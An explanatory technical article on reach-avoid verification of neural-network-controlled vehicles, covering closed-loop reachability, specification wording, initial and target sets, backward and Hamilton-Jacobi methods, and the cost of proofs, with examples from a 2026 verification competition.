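# Reach-avoid verification of a neural-network controlled autonomous vehicle: what a closed-loop safety case requires

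## What does it mean to verify a vehicle steered by a neural network?

Reach-avoid verification is a kind of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to settle whether a system meets a requirement. Here, the requirement is that a vehicle steered by a neural network must reach a target region within a time limit, from every state in a chosen starting set, without ever entering a forbidden region on the way. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the function turns measurements such as position and heading into sensible steering commands. Because the steering rules are never written down, people can't check them by reading them.

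Such a proof can serve as evidence in a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. For a driverless shuttle, part of the argument might be that the shuttle never hits the kerb when it pulls into a stop, and a proof about that manoeuvre would support this claim. The first international regulation for fully driverless systems, which a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026, takes a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

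### Once round the loop

Verifying a vehicle steered by a neural network means verifying the closed loop, in which the vehicle and its controller act on each other. The vehicle's state is the few numbers that describe it at a given moment, such as two coordinates and a heading for a simple car. The controller reads the state, and the network computes a steering command from it. The car then moves with that command held constant for one control step, perhaps a tenth of a second. At the end of the step, the controller reads the new state and the cycle repeats.

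Engineers call this arrangement sample-and-hold. Xiang and Johnson (2018), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, give the practical reason for it: a network needs some time to compute its output, so it can only issue commands at intervals. In its simplest form their equation is

u(t) = Φ(x(tₖ)) for tₖ ≤ t < tₖ₊₁

where x is the state, Φ is the network, u is the command and tₖ is the moment of the k-th reading. The command at time t depends on where the car was at the last reading, not on where it is now. A car doing 10 metres per second with a control step of 0.1 seconds covers a metre on each command.

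The other half of the loop is the vehicle, and a proof needs equations for it. Control engineers call the thing under control the plant, so these equations are the plant model. A small example comes from Fan, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*. Their corridor car drives at constant speed between walls and past a square obstacle towards a target region, and steering is the only thing its network controls. The whole plant model is three equations:

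ẋ = v cos θ,  ẏ = v sin θ,  θ̇ = u

Here x and y are the car's coordinates, θ is its heading, v is its speed, and dots mark rates of change. The car always moves the way it points, and the steering command sets how fast it turns. The model leaves out tyres, mass and wind.

The hold can decide the result of a verification, even though it looks like an implementation detail. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of a yearly friendly competition between verification tools for such loops. In one test problem, a network must bring a pendulum into a safe range of angles within half a second and keep it there. Three tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach) modelled the hold, with a control step of 0.05 seconds, and proved that the controller succeeds. The fourth, immrax, can only treat the network as acting continuously, and for the same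 network and pendulum it found a starting point from which the pendulum arrives too late.

### Why checking the network alone is not enough

A simpler approach, taken in much research, is to leave out the vehicle and prove that the network's output always stays within a given range for a given range of inputs. The most popular test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose large table of rules researchers compressed into 45 small networks. A typical property to prove is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network commands a turn.

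In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analyzed the networks together with the aircraft's motion and found collisions, usually in less than a minute of computing. In one collision, the networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, at about 60,000 feet. The turn is the right response, but the aircraft is too slow to get clear in time. In a more disturbing case, the aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path, and the networks steer it back in. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys every command instantly and an intruder that flies straight, so sensor errors, delayed responses and intruder maneuvers cannot explain the collisions.

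An error at one control step also affects later steps. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and its network turns it 0.1 radians per second (about 6 degrees per second) too fast. After one control step of 0.1 seconds, the car is only half a centimetre off its line. If the same error persists, the car is half a metre off after one second and about 12 metres off after five. In a real loop the error changes, because the network receives the displaced state as input and outputs a different command. That command may bring the car back or push it further out, depending on how the network and the vehicle behave together.

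As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains, a network that learns by imitation trains on the states that its expert visited. Small errors carry the machine into states that the expert seldom or never visited, where the network is more likely to err again. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that, for some control problems, any smooth and deterministic imitator makes errors in operation that exceed its errors on the training data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This holds even where the system would damp out disturbances on its own. It is a worst-case result, and the same paper shows that plain imitation works when the expert's demonstrations spread widely enough over the possible states. Even so, a network's accuracy on its test data is not enough to show that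 the car will stay close to the intended path.

### Following a set of cars instead of one

A starting set contains infinitely many states, too many to check one by one, so verification tools follow the whole set at once. The reachable set at a given time is the set of all states the closed loop can be in at that time. If a car may start anywhere in a parking bay, its reachable set two seconds later contains every combination of position and heading it could have by then.

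*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one verification tool, notes that computing that patch exactly is generally intractable for nonlinear motion under a network's control. In practice, the tool computes an over-approximation, a set that certainly contains the true reachable set and is usually larger. In the parking example, this could be a rectangle large enough to contain the whole patch. The tool then starts the next control step from the full rectangle, including the corners where no real car can be, so the excess from one step carries into the next.

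Reachable sets computed only at the moments of reading don't show where the car could be between readings. A car can be clear of a bollard at one reading and at the next, but clip it in between. A flowpipe is a chain of over-approximations that covers every instant of a time interval and contains every path the car could take. Some analyses don't cover every instant. Bak and Tran, for simplicity, checked for collisions only once per second of flight.

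### Verified, falsified, unknown

The first possible verdict is *verified*. Write R for the true reachable set over the whole time interval, Rₑ for its over-approximation and A for the avoid set, the states the vehicle must never enter. Xiang and Johnson's lemma takes one line: R lies inside Rₑ, so if Rₑ and A have no point in common, R and A have none either. If even the oversized tunnel misses the obstacle, every real car misses it. (For the other half of the requirement, the over-approximation must at some point lie wholly inside the target, because a mere overlap would leave room for cars that never arrive.)

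For example, in a driving problem from the 2026 competition, one car follows another, the leader suddenly brakes, and the follower's network must keep a safe distance for the next five seconds. The network issues 50 commands in that time. The initial gap is between 79 and 100 metres, and the safe distance is 10 metres plus the distance the follower travels in 1.4 seconds, or about 52 metres at its initial speed. All four tools proved that the gap never falls below the safe distance from any permitted start, and each took at most four seconds.

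*Falsified* means that the requirement provably fails, and one run that violates it is enough to show this. For a double pendulum in the same competition, JuliaReach found a violation within eighteen control steps by starting from a single corner of the starting set. An ordinary simulation only approximates the motion, so when a simulated run fails, CORA recomputes it with guaranteed bounds before reporting a violation.

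People misread the third verdict, *unknown*. It means that the over-approximation touches the obstacle but the tool has no failing run to show. A real car may hit the obstacle, or the part that touches may be slack that no car ever reaches. Xie and Alanwar (2026) write in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* that the verdict "carries no information", because it occurs for both unsafe and safe systems. For example, CORA returned *unknown* after 5.6 seconds on the double pendulum's second controller. CROWN-Reach proved the requirement in 67 seconds by cutting the starting set into 225 pieces, and JuliaReach proved it in nearly 14 minutes with 72 pieces. CORA's verdict therefore reflected its limited precision on that problem and didn't indicate whether the pendulum was safe.

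The corridor car ran into the same verdict. Its original network came back as *unknown*, although the simulated runs reached the target without a collision. Fan and colleagues put much of the trouble down to the network's large Lipschitz bound, an upper limit on how much the output can change per unit change in the input:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

With a bound L of 10, two cars 0.01 metres apart with the same heading get steering commands that differ by at most 0.1. With a bound of 200, the limit is 2, which is the difference between full left and full right on a steering scale from −1 to 1. A tool that relies on this bound therefore has to allow for any steering command.

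The remedy was distillation, which means training a new network, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher. For the corridor car, the training program looked up the original network's steering command at many positions and headings, then trained a second network to steer in nearly the same way but with gentler changes from one place to the next. The distilled network could be proved to meet the requirement, but it is a different controller, so the proof applies to a car driving with the new network, not the original.

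### What simulation can and cannot settle

Even if all the corridor car's simulated runs succeeded, they could not replace a proof, because any finite number of runs leaves almost all starting states untried, and the car could fail from one of those. Simulation is still good at finding failures. It also takes little compute and can handle very complicated systems, and Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) note in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that industry uses it widely for these reasons.

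How much this matters depends on how rare the failures are, which Bak and Tran measured. They already knew that their aircraft system was unsafe, so they could test whether random simulation would reveal it. They ran batches of 1.5 million simulations, the number an earlier study of the system had used, and repeated each batch a hundred times. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch found 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, the average was 0.07. That is seven collisions in 150 million runs, so at least 93 of the hundred batches found none and would have made the system look safe. The random runs were also misleading about which speeds were dangerous. In the vertically closing collisions they found, the system's own aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second, but Bak and Tran's set-based search found a collision at 964.

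The earlier study did, however, include sensor noise and realistic manoeuvres, which Bak and Tran left out, and it estimated the probability of a near collision at about one in ten thousand encounters. A reach-avoid proof gives no such probability, but it can cover every state in a chosen region. When Bak and Tran restricted the network-controlled aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved in 32 minutes that no collision occurs at any of the one-second checks, for a version of the system that rounds its measurements before passing them to the networks.

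Some problems can so far be checked only by simulation. In one problem from the 2026 competition, a spacecraft must approach another without exceeding a speed limit that depends on the distance between them. Simulated approaches appear safe, but CORA and JuliaReach both returned *unknown*, and JuliaReach could complete a proof only after the range of starting velocities was halved. On most problems, CORA first simulates random runs to look for a violation and attempts a proof only if it finds none.

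## How is a reach-avoid requirement written down?

A reach-avoid specification has six parts: the plant model, the network, the initial set X₀, the target set G, the avoid set A and the time limit, or horizon, T. It holds if every run that starts in X₀ reaches G by time T and stays out of A from time 0 to T. Fan and colleagues define the corridor car's problem in almost these words. They also assume that the plant model is well behaved enough for each starting state to have exactly one path, so a given start either always succeeds or always fails.

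A tool that follows whole sets of cars needs a version in terms of sets, and Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*, give the usual one. Divide the horizon into N steps and write R(k) for the reachable set after k steps. The specification holds if

R(N) ⊆ G  and  R(k) ∩ A(k) = ∅ for k = 0, 1, …, N

The symbol ⊆ means "lies inside", and the second condition means R(k) and A(k) have no state in common. So every car is in the target at the last step, and no car is in the avoid set at any step. The avoid set has a step number because obstacles can move. If a cyclist crosses the lane between steps 10 and 20, the crossing point belongs to A(10) through A(20), but the car may drive over it at step 30.

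In practice, the tool runs this test on over-approximations. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) applies the test to a loop with noisy sensors and outside disturbances. The paper assumes only that the noise stays within known limits, so R(k) must contain every state that any permitted noise could produce.

Proving that a vehicle reaches its destination does not prove that it avoids collisions, or vice versa. In *Model Checking Collision Avoidance of Nonlinear Autonomous Vehicles*, Gu, Seceleanu and colleagues checked the two requirements separately for a conventional collision-avoidance algorithm with no neural network. With two moving obstacles on the map, their tool took 43 minutes to prove that the vehicle always reaches its destination and under eight seconds to find a collision. Both results were correct because the simulated vehicle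 does not stop when it hits something.

### Arriving separately or together

In ordinary language, "every car reaches the target within the time limit" lets each car arrive at its own time. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write the requirement this way:

for every x in X₀ there is a step k ≤ N at which the car from x is in G

Swapping the order of the two conditions gives a stricter requirement:

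there is a step k ≤ N at which the cars from every x in X₀ are all in G

We can call these the own-time and common-time versions. Suppose two cars drive along a straight road at a constant 1 metre per second, and the target is the stretch between the 10-metre and 11-metre marks. The car that starts at 0 metres is in the target from 10 to 11 seconds, and the car that starts 3 metres further back is there from 13 to 14 seconds. With a limit of 15 seconds, the own-time version holds because both cars arrive, but the common-time version fails because they are never in the target at the same time. The test from *Reach-SDP* is stricter than the common-time version because it also fixes the common time in advance, at step N.

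Fan, Huang and colleagues state their problem in the own-time version in *ReachNN*, but their tool, ReachNN*, reports success only when the whole reachable set lies inside the target at a single time. If the set only overlaps the target, the tool returns *unknown*. It would return *unknown* for the two cars on the straight road even if it could compute the reachable set perfectly. A positive verdict is still valid, because cars that are all in the target at the same time have all reached it. But some *unknown* verdicts result from how the test is worded, and computing the reachable set more precisely won't remove them.

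The mismatch affects more than one tool. Engineers often write timed requirements in signal temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *Formal synthesis of closed-form sampled-data controllers for nonlinear continuous-time systems* (2020) points out that the meaning of such a formula for a single path does not carry over directly to a reachable set. Kochdumper and Bak (2023), in *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, show a system that meets its requirement on every path, although a check of the whole reachable set classifies it as unsafe. To fix this for linear systems, they record which parts of the initial set satisfy each condition at each moment.

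A cruder remedy is to cut the initial set into pieces and test each piece separately. Both cars then pass the test, one at 10 seconds and the other at 13. Akinwande and colleagues combine both versions in their FABRIC method. Its forward analysis uses the own-time version. Its backward analysis uses the common-time version, because it computes the set of states that are certain to be in the target after a given number of steps and requires one such set to contain all of X₀.

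### Passing through, staying, and driving on

A shuttle that rolls through its stop at 30 kilometres per hour has reached the stop. If it is supposed to halt there, the requirement must be to reach the target and stay, which means that the reachable set lies inside G throughout an interval:

R(t) ⊆ G for all t from t₁ to T

The pendulum problem described earlier and two others from the competition have this form. A quadrotor must climb to a height between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there until the end of a five-second run. A cart balancing a pole must keep its position and the pole's angle within 0.001 of zero from the eighth second to the tenth. Requiring cars to stay in the target also removes the difference between the own-time and common-time versions, because cars that stay once they arrive are all in the target at time T.

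The requirement also has to specify whether the car must stay out of the avoid set for the whole horizon or only until it arrives. Suppose the horizon is 30 seconds, and a shuttle reaches its stop after 20 seconds but clips the kerb at 25 seconds as it pulls away. The shuttle fails "always avoid the kerb, and eventually reach the stop" but passes "avoid the kerb until you reach the stop", because "until" places no condition on what happens after arrival.

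Both forms are in current use. *Closing the Loop* requires avoidance at every step of the horizon. *Necessary and Sufficient Lyapunov-Like Conditions for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) uses the "until" form and sets no deadline. It also uses the term "reach-avoid" for a different problem, which is whether some sequence of commands would bring the vehicle safely to the target rather than whether a particular network does so. ReachNN* stops computing as soon as the whole set is in the target, so its proof covers only the "until" form. A safety case would need a separate proof for pulling away from the stop.

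### Collisions between readings

The test from *Reach-SDP* checks the reachable set only at whole steps. For example, suppose a car, treated as a point for now, travels at 10 metres per second with a control step of 0.1 seconds, and a post blocks the road from 4.3 to 4.7 metres. The car is at 4 metres after 0.4 seconds and at 5 metres after 0.5 seconds. Neither position is in the avoid set, so the car passes the test, even though it runs through the post between 0.43 and 0.47 seconds.

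A flowpipe closes this gap, and so does requiring some clearance at each step. The car travels 1 metre between readings, so it is never more than half a metre from one of its checked positions. If each checked position is more than half a metre from the post, the car cannot touch the post in between. Gu and colleagues use a similar rule for moving obstacles, in which the time between checks must be no longer than L/V, where L is the required clearance and V is the obstacles' top speed.

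Only the avoid half has this problem, because if all the cars are in the target at one instant, they have reached it, whatever happened between readings. Kochdumper and Bak describe the common practice of alternately computing a set for each instant and a set for each interval between instants. A tool can then check the target with the smaller instant sets and the obstacles with the interval sets. JuliaReach checked the target this way on the competition's unicycle problem, where the vehicle arrives only at the last moment. It used the set at exactly 10 seconds because the set for the whole last interval was larger.

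The model may also approximate the car's motion between steps. *Closing the Loop* uses forward Euler, which multiplies the state's rate of change by the length of the step and adds the result to the old state. A car that moves at speed 1 and turns at rate 1 for 0.2 time units drifts about 0.02 units sideways. Under forward Euler, it moves straight ahead for that step and turns only at the end. A proof for the stepped model therefore applies to a car that moves slightly differently from one that turns continuously.

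### The corridor car in full

With the speed v set to 1 and the steering command u limited to between −1 and 1, the corridor car's three equations become:

ẋ = cos θ,  ẏ = sin θ,  θ̇ = u,  −1 ≤ u ≤ 1

Its initial and target sets each give a range for x, a range for y and a range for the heading θ in radians:

X₀ = [−4.5, −4.4] × [0, 0.1] × [0, 0.1]

G = [1.5, 2.25] × [−3.5, −2.75] × [−π, π]

The car starts somewhere in a square 0.1 units wide and points along the x-axis or up to 6 degrees to the left of it. The target is a larger square, below and to the right. To reach it, the car has to turn a corner and get past a square obstacle in the middle of the corridor. The avoid set consists of the walls and this obstacle, which Fan and colleagues draw without giving coordinates. The horizon is 40 control steps, and the original network learned from a controller designed to reach the target at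 the 40th.

Fan and colleagues do not give the length of a control step, but the distance to the target implies a minimum. The farthest starting point is 6.6 units from the nearest point of the target in a straight line, ignoring walls. At speed 1, the vehicle needs at least 6.6 time units to cover that distance, so each of the 40 steps must last at least about a sixth of a time unit.

Constant speed also prevents the car from stopping. It can't circle inside the target either, because its tightest turning circle is 2 units across and the target is 0.75 units wide. Any car that enters must leave within about 1.1 time units, so no network could meet a reach-and-stay requirement here. For the same reason, two cars on the same route more than about 1.1 units apart are never in the target together. The common-time test works for this problem because the initial set is so small.

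The target's heading range, [−π, π], lets the car arrive pointing in any direction, including straight at a wall. If it has to drive on afterwards, a proof of arrival may not be worth much. (Strictly, the range also excludes a car that has made an extra full turn, because θ in these equations keeps counting past π. The competition's navigation problem avoids this by letting the heading range run from −∞ to ∞.)

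### Giving the car a body

The corridor car's state describes a single point, which can pass a corner that a real car would scrape. The standard fix is to enlarge the obstacles. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide fits inside a circle of radius 2.42 metres around its centre, so if every obstacle is extended by 2.42 metres in all directions, the whole car avoids the real obstacles whenever its centre avoids the enlarged ones. Each enlarged obstacle is the Minkowski sum of the original and a disc of radius 2.42 metres, which is the set formed by adding every point of one to every point of the other.

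A single circle large enough to cover a car also covers a lot of empty space beside it. In a corridor 5 metres wide, expanding both walls inward by the circle's radius of 2.42 metres leaves its centre a strip about 15 centimetres wide. Three circles of radius 1.17 metres, spaced 1.5 metres apart along the car, also cover it and leave each centre about 2.7 metres to move in. But the positions of the front and rear circles depend on the car's heading, so the same spot can be safe when the car points along the corridor and forbidden when it points across.

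Enlarging the obstacles can also allow for a vehicle that strays from its planned path. Gu and colleagues prove that a vehicle that always stays within a distance L of the plan will avoid the obstacles and reach the goal area if the plan keeps more than L away from every obstacle and passes through a point at least L inside the goal area. In effect, these conditions enlarge the obstacles and shrink the goal area. The goal area must also shrink to account for the car's body if the whole car, not just its centre, is required to end up inside a parking bay.

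### Three driving problems from the 2026 competition

Only one of the three driving-type problems in the competition report by Sasaki and colleagues has both a target and an obstacle. The corridor car is in the last row for comparison.

| Problem | Horizon | Target | Avoid set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 s | None | Gap to the leader below 10 m plus 1.4 s of travel |
| Unicycle | 10 s | Near the origin, with heading within 0.06 rad and speed within 0.3 of zero | None |
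| Navigation | 6 s | Within 0.5 of the origin in x and y, at exactly 6 s | A square obstacle, throughout |
| Corridor car | 40 steps | A square 0.75 wide, any heading | Walls and a square obstacle |

In the cruise-control problem, the avoid set depends on both the gap to the leader and the follower's speed. The minimum safe gap is 38 metres at 20 metres per second and 52 metres at 30, so a gap of 50 metres is safe at the lower speed and forbidden at the higher one. The specification has no target set, so a follower that brakes to a halt as soon as the leader slows would satisfy it, even though the controller is supposed to hold a set speed of 30 metres per second when the road allows.

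The unicycle is a simple car model in which the network controls both acceleration and steering. It starts a little over 10 units from the origin and has 50 control steps to reach the target. The target also limits heading and speed, so the vehicle must arrive almost at rest and pointing the right way, a task much closer to parking than the corridor car's. There is no avoid set, so the vehicle may take any route.

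In the navigation problem, a robot starts at rest near the point (3, 3) and must be near the origin exactly six seconds later. The obstacle covers the square from 1 to 2 in both coordinates, which blocks the straight path to the origin. A robot that reaches the goal after four seconds but leaves before the sixth fails, because only its position at six seconds counts towards reaching the goal. The goal region doesn't restrict heading or speed, so a robot passes even if it is crossing the region at full speed at that moment.

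Loose wording can make even a simple specification hard to interpret. In a problem about controlling a rotating body, the report states that the system should not reach an unsafe set within three seconds, but then gives the aim as showing that this "does not hold". Three tools nevertheless list the problem as *verified*. The results table lists immrax's result as *falsified*, but the accompanying text describes a successful verification. The competition currently distributes its specifications as plain text, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest a standard file format that would state the initial set and the type of property explicitly.

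## How are the initial set and the target region chosen?

The initial set should cover the states in which the vehicle is likely to start, because the proof does not apply outside it. If the set is too large, however, it may include states from which no controller could succeed, and the requirement then fails however good the network is. Fan and colleagues give no reason for starting the corridor car in a box 0.1 units wide, but a test problem doesn't need one. For a real vehicle, engineers can derive the initial set from its expected driving conditions, the error in its position estimate, the states in which the previous manoeuvre can end, or a backward calculation from the target.

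### Where the vehicle will start

The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which an automated vehicle is designed, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Suppose a shuttle 2 metres wide approaches its stop in a 3.5-metre lane at 20 to 30 kilometres per hour. The initial set then covers that range of speeds and positions of the shuttle's centre up to 0.75 metres to either side of the middle of the lane. Rain goes into the plant model instead, because it changes how the shuttle responds to commands.

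Real driving usually covers a much wider range of conditions than a test problem. In the competition's cruise-control problem, the follower starts at 30 to 30.2 metres per second and the leader at 32 to 32.2. A motorway system might have to handle anything from 20 to 33 for both cars. Dividing each car's range into intervals of 0.2 gives 65 × 65 = 4,225 combinations. JuliaReach took half a second for one of them, so at that rate all of them would take about 35 minutes. Verification would rightly fail for some, such as those where a fast follower is closing on a slow leader.

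The second source is localisation error, because a controller that takes over receives only an estimate of the vehicle's state. Suppose the corridor car's estimate can be off by up to 0.05 in each coordinate and in heading. If the network takes over only when the estimate is at the centre of the initial set, the true state can be anywhere in that box. If the network may take over at any estimate inside the box, the initial set must grow by 0.05 on every side, which makes its volume eight times as large. In general, the initial set is the Minkowski sum of the set of permitted estimates and the set of possible errors.

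Engineers have to measure those errors, and the result can depend on what share of them the analysis covers. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) studied a taxiing aircraft that estimates its position from camera images. They measured the errors on simulated runway images, set limits that covered a chosen share of them, and allowed any error within those limits throughout the run. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway when the limits covered 99.68% of the errors, but found the same controller unsafe when they covered 99.7%.

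The same paper models a rover that has the corridor car's equations of motion and drives in the dark at 1 metre per second. Its position error grows by 0.1 metres per second along each axis, and its heading error by 0.02 radians per second. After five seconds without headlights, the rover could be anywhere in a square 1 metre wide, with its heading anywhere in a range of 0.2 radians. If the corridor car's unit of length is a metre, this region is 200 times the size of the car's initial set.

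When one manoeuvre follows another, the end states of the first are the initial states of the second. Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros (2022), in *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives*, apply this to aerial vehicles that must visit several regions in a given order. They split the mission into reach-avoid tasks, with a separate network to steer towards each region. A drone's state on reaching a region may depend on its route, so they keep a separate initial set for each route.

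### Working backwards from the target

Forward analysis requires an initial set. Backward reachability works back from the target to the initial states that lead to it, so it shows in general where safety is guaranteed (*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, 2026).

A gust of wind can send the same car to different places. Akinwande and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that must reach a set from the states that may reach it. Write next(x, t) for all the states the vehicle could be in t steps after starting at x:

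must(G, t) = { x : next(x, t) ⊆ G }

may(A, t) = { x : next(x, t) ∩ A ≠ ∅ }

An initial state is acceptable only if it must reach the target and cannot enter the avoid set. The tool needs to under-approximate the set of states that must reach the target (the must-set), so that every state it includes really does reach it. It needs to over-approximate the set of states that may enter the avoid set (the may-set), so that it misses none of them. An initial set is safe to use if it lies inside the computed must-set for some step and shares no state with the computed may-set at any step.

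The distinction is easy to miss. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, an earlier and shorter paper by Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), defined only the must-set and used it for the avoid set too. Under that definition, a car counts as safe even if some gusts would blow it into a post, as long as other gusts would not.

Running a network backwards is hard because many inputs give the same output. A ReLU, the most common building block, outputs zero for every negative input, so an output of zero could have come from infinitely many inputs. Everett and colleagues avoid inverting the network altogether. For vehicles with linear equations of motion, their method goes back one control step at a time:

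1. Ignore the network, and compute a box that contains every state from which some permitted command would bring the vehicle into the target.
2. Compute upper and lower bounds on the network's command within that box.
3. Keep only the states that land in the target under every command between the bounds.

The states that remain become the target for the step before.

For example, a car on a straight road can move between 0 and 2 metres per step, and its target is the stretch from 10 to 11 metres. Some command brings it into the target from anywhere between 8 and 11 metres. Suppose the network always moves the car between 0.9 and 1.3 metres per step. The car is then certain to land in the target after one step only if it starts between 9.1 metres, where the shortest move reaches 10, and 9.7 metres, where the longest move reaches 11. The same bounds guarantee arrival in two steps only from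 between 8.2 and 8.4 metres, and no starting position guarantees arrival in three. The network may well succeed from three steps away, but these bounds are too loose to prove it.

For nonlinear motion, Akinwande and colleagues first compute a box that is too large, then shrink it towards its centre until the set computed forward from it fits inside the target. Each trial size requires another forward computation, so they use few backward steps. Of the unicycle's 50 control steps, they compute 47 forward from the initial set and three backward from the target. The proof succeeds if the forward set lies inside the backward set. *BernBRS* (2026) extends such methods to networks built from Bernstein polynomials.

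### A value for every starting state

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, an older method, leaves out the network and computes what the best possible controller could do. It assigns each state a value that is zero or negative if success is possible from that state and positive if it is not.

The value combines two distances. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the target, counted as negative inside the target. Let h(x) be the depth of x inside an obstacle, counted as negative outside, so a car 0.4 units from the nearest wall has h = −0.4. If the vehicle must be in the target at the final time T, the values obey a rule from *Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for reach-avoid differential games* (2009). Without disturbances, it is:

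V(x, T) = max{ l(x), h(x) }

V(x, t) = min over commands of max{ largest h on the way to x′, V(x′, t + α) }

Here x′ is the state the command leads to after a short time α. The computation starts at time T, where the first line gives the value at every grid point. It then moves back one time step at a time, using the second line to compute the values at each step from those at the following time step.

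Suppose that at some grid point the car can steer left, straight or right. Steering left leads to a state with value 0.3, from which the car can no longer succeed. Steering right leads to a state with value −0.2 but cuts 0.05 into a corner on the way, so it scores 0.05. Going straight leads to a state with value −0.1 and stays 0.4 clear of the walls, so it scores −0.1. The point gets the lowest score, −0.1, as its value. From there, the best run ends at least 0.1 inside the target and never comes closer than 0.1 to an obstacle.

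Fan and colleagues built the corridor car's first controller from such a map. They used a program called the Level Set Toolbox to find the best command for each state, with step 40 as the final time. They then trained the original network on 1.3 million of these state-command pairs.

In *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints*, Fisac, Chen and colleagues (2014) allow arrival at any time up to T, and let the target and obstacles move without adding time as a grid dimension. This keeps the grid smaller, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 points per dimension, the corridor car's three state variables need a million grid points, and six would need a trillion.

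The map sets an outer limit on the initial set, which should exclude every start with a positive value because no controller can succeed from there. A negative value does not guarantee that a particular network will succeed. Lin and colleagues computed the unsafe starts for their rover under an expert controller and under a network trained to imitate it. The network's unsafe region was consistently larger, which they attributed partly to imitation errors and partly to loose bounds on the network's output.

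The choice of tool also affects how much of the start region is ruled out as unsafe. In a simpler test with one obstacle, Lin and colleagues' grid method ruled out about 9% of the rover's state space over 2.5 seconds. NNV, which tracks sets of states instead of using a grid, ruled out about 29% for the same network. By contrast, simulation of the expert controller ruled out too little, because 10,000 random runs from every grid point still missed many unsafe starts.

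Engineers can also choose the sets before training the network. The method in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) computes backward reachable sets first, then uses them to guide training.

### How large should the target be?

A target must be large enough to contain the over-approximation and small enough that being inside it counts as success. Suppose a shuttle must stop within 0.2 metres of a mark so that its door lines up with a ramp. All real runs end within 0.1 metres of the mark, but the tool adds 0.15 metres of slack on each side, so the smallest target it can prove extends 0.25 metres either way. Enlarging the target to that size would allow a proof, but would also count stops that miss the ramp as successes. To prove the original requirement, the engineers need a more precise tool, a smaller initial set or a network that brings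 the runs closer together.

The corridor car has an easy target, 7.5 times as wide as its initial set. CartPole, the competition's problem of a cart balancing a pole, has a much harder one. The cart starts up to 0.1 from the middle of its track and must end within 0.001 of it, so its range of positions has to shrink a hundredfold. No tool proved that the cart reaches this target from the full initial set.

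If another manoeuvre follows, the target must also lie inside the set from which the next controller has a proof:

G₁ ⊆ X₀,₂

The corridor car's target would be hard to use in this way because it allows any heading, even straight at a wall. The practical fix is to limit the target to headings the next controller can handle, then prove the first manoeuvre again.

### What happens after the time limit?

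A proof up to time T does not cover what the vehicle does afterwards. With chaining, another controller with its own proof takes over at T. One way to connect the proofs, used by Wang and colleagues, is to start each one from the states in which the previous manoeuvre can end. This keeps the initial sets small, but every route needs its own series of proofs. If a shuttle can enter a junction in three ways and leave in four, it needs three proofs for entering and twelve for leaving, one for each combination of entry and exit.

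Alternatively, the engineers can agree on one hand-over set in the middle of the junction. Every entry must end inside it, and every exit must succeed from every state in it. That takes seven proofs instead of fifteen, and replacing one entry controller means redoing only one of them. But the shared set must be large enough for all three entries, which makes each exit harder to prove.

A value map can help in choosing the hand-over set. *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) defines a task's feasible set as the states from which some control succeeds whatever the environment does. A hand-over set should lie inside the feasible set of every manoeuvre that might follow, because no controller can guarantee a manoeuvre's success from outside its feasible set.

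The chain can end in a set S that the vehicle never leaves. To prove this, the tool computes one control step from all of S. If every trajectory ends the step in S without touching an obstacle, the same holds for every later step. The simplest case is a parked shuttle with its brakes on. The corridor car can't stop, but it could drive a circuit whose last manoeuvre ends inside the initial set of the first. The competition's stay-in-place problems require less. A proof for the quadrotor, for example, covers only its five-second run.

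### The cost of covering a start region

The corridor car's proof covers one small box. Suppose the car could instead start anywhere in a square 1 unit wide, with its heading anywhere in a range of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees). Boxes of side 0.1 would fill this region in a 10 × 10 × 5 arrangement, which makes 500 runs. The one successful run in 2019 took 4,657 seconds. If every box took as long and succeeded, the total would be:

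500 × 4,657 s = 2,328,500 s ≈ 27 days

That is the time on one machine. The runs are independent, so 500 machines would finish in 78 minutes. Halving the side of each box from 0.1 to 0.05 would give 4,000 boxes, which would take about 216 days on one machine if the time per run stayed the same. For a vehicle with six state variables, halving every side multiplies the number of boxes by 64.

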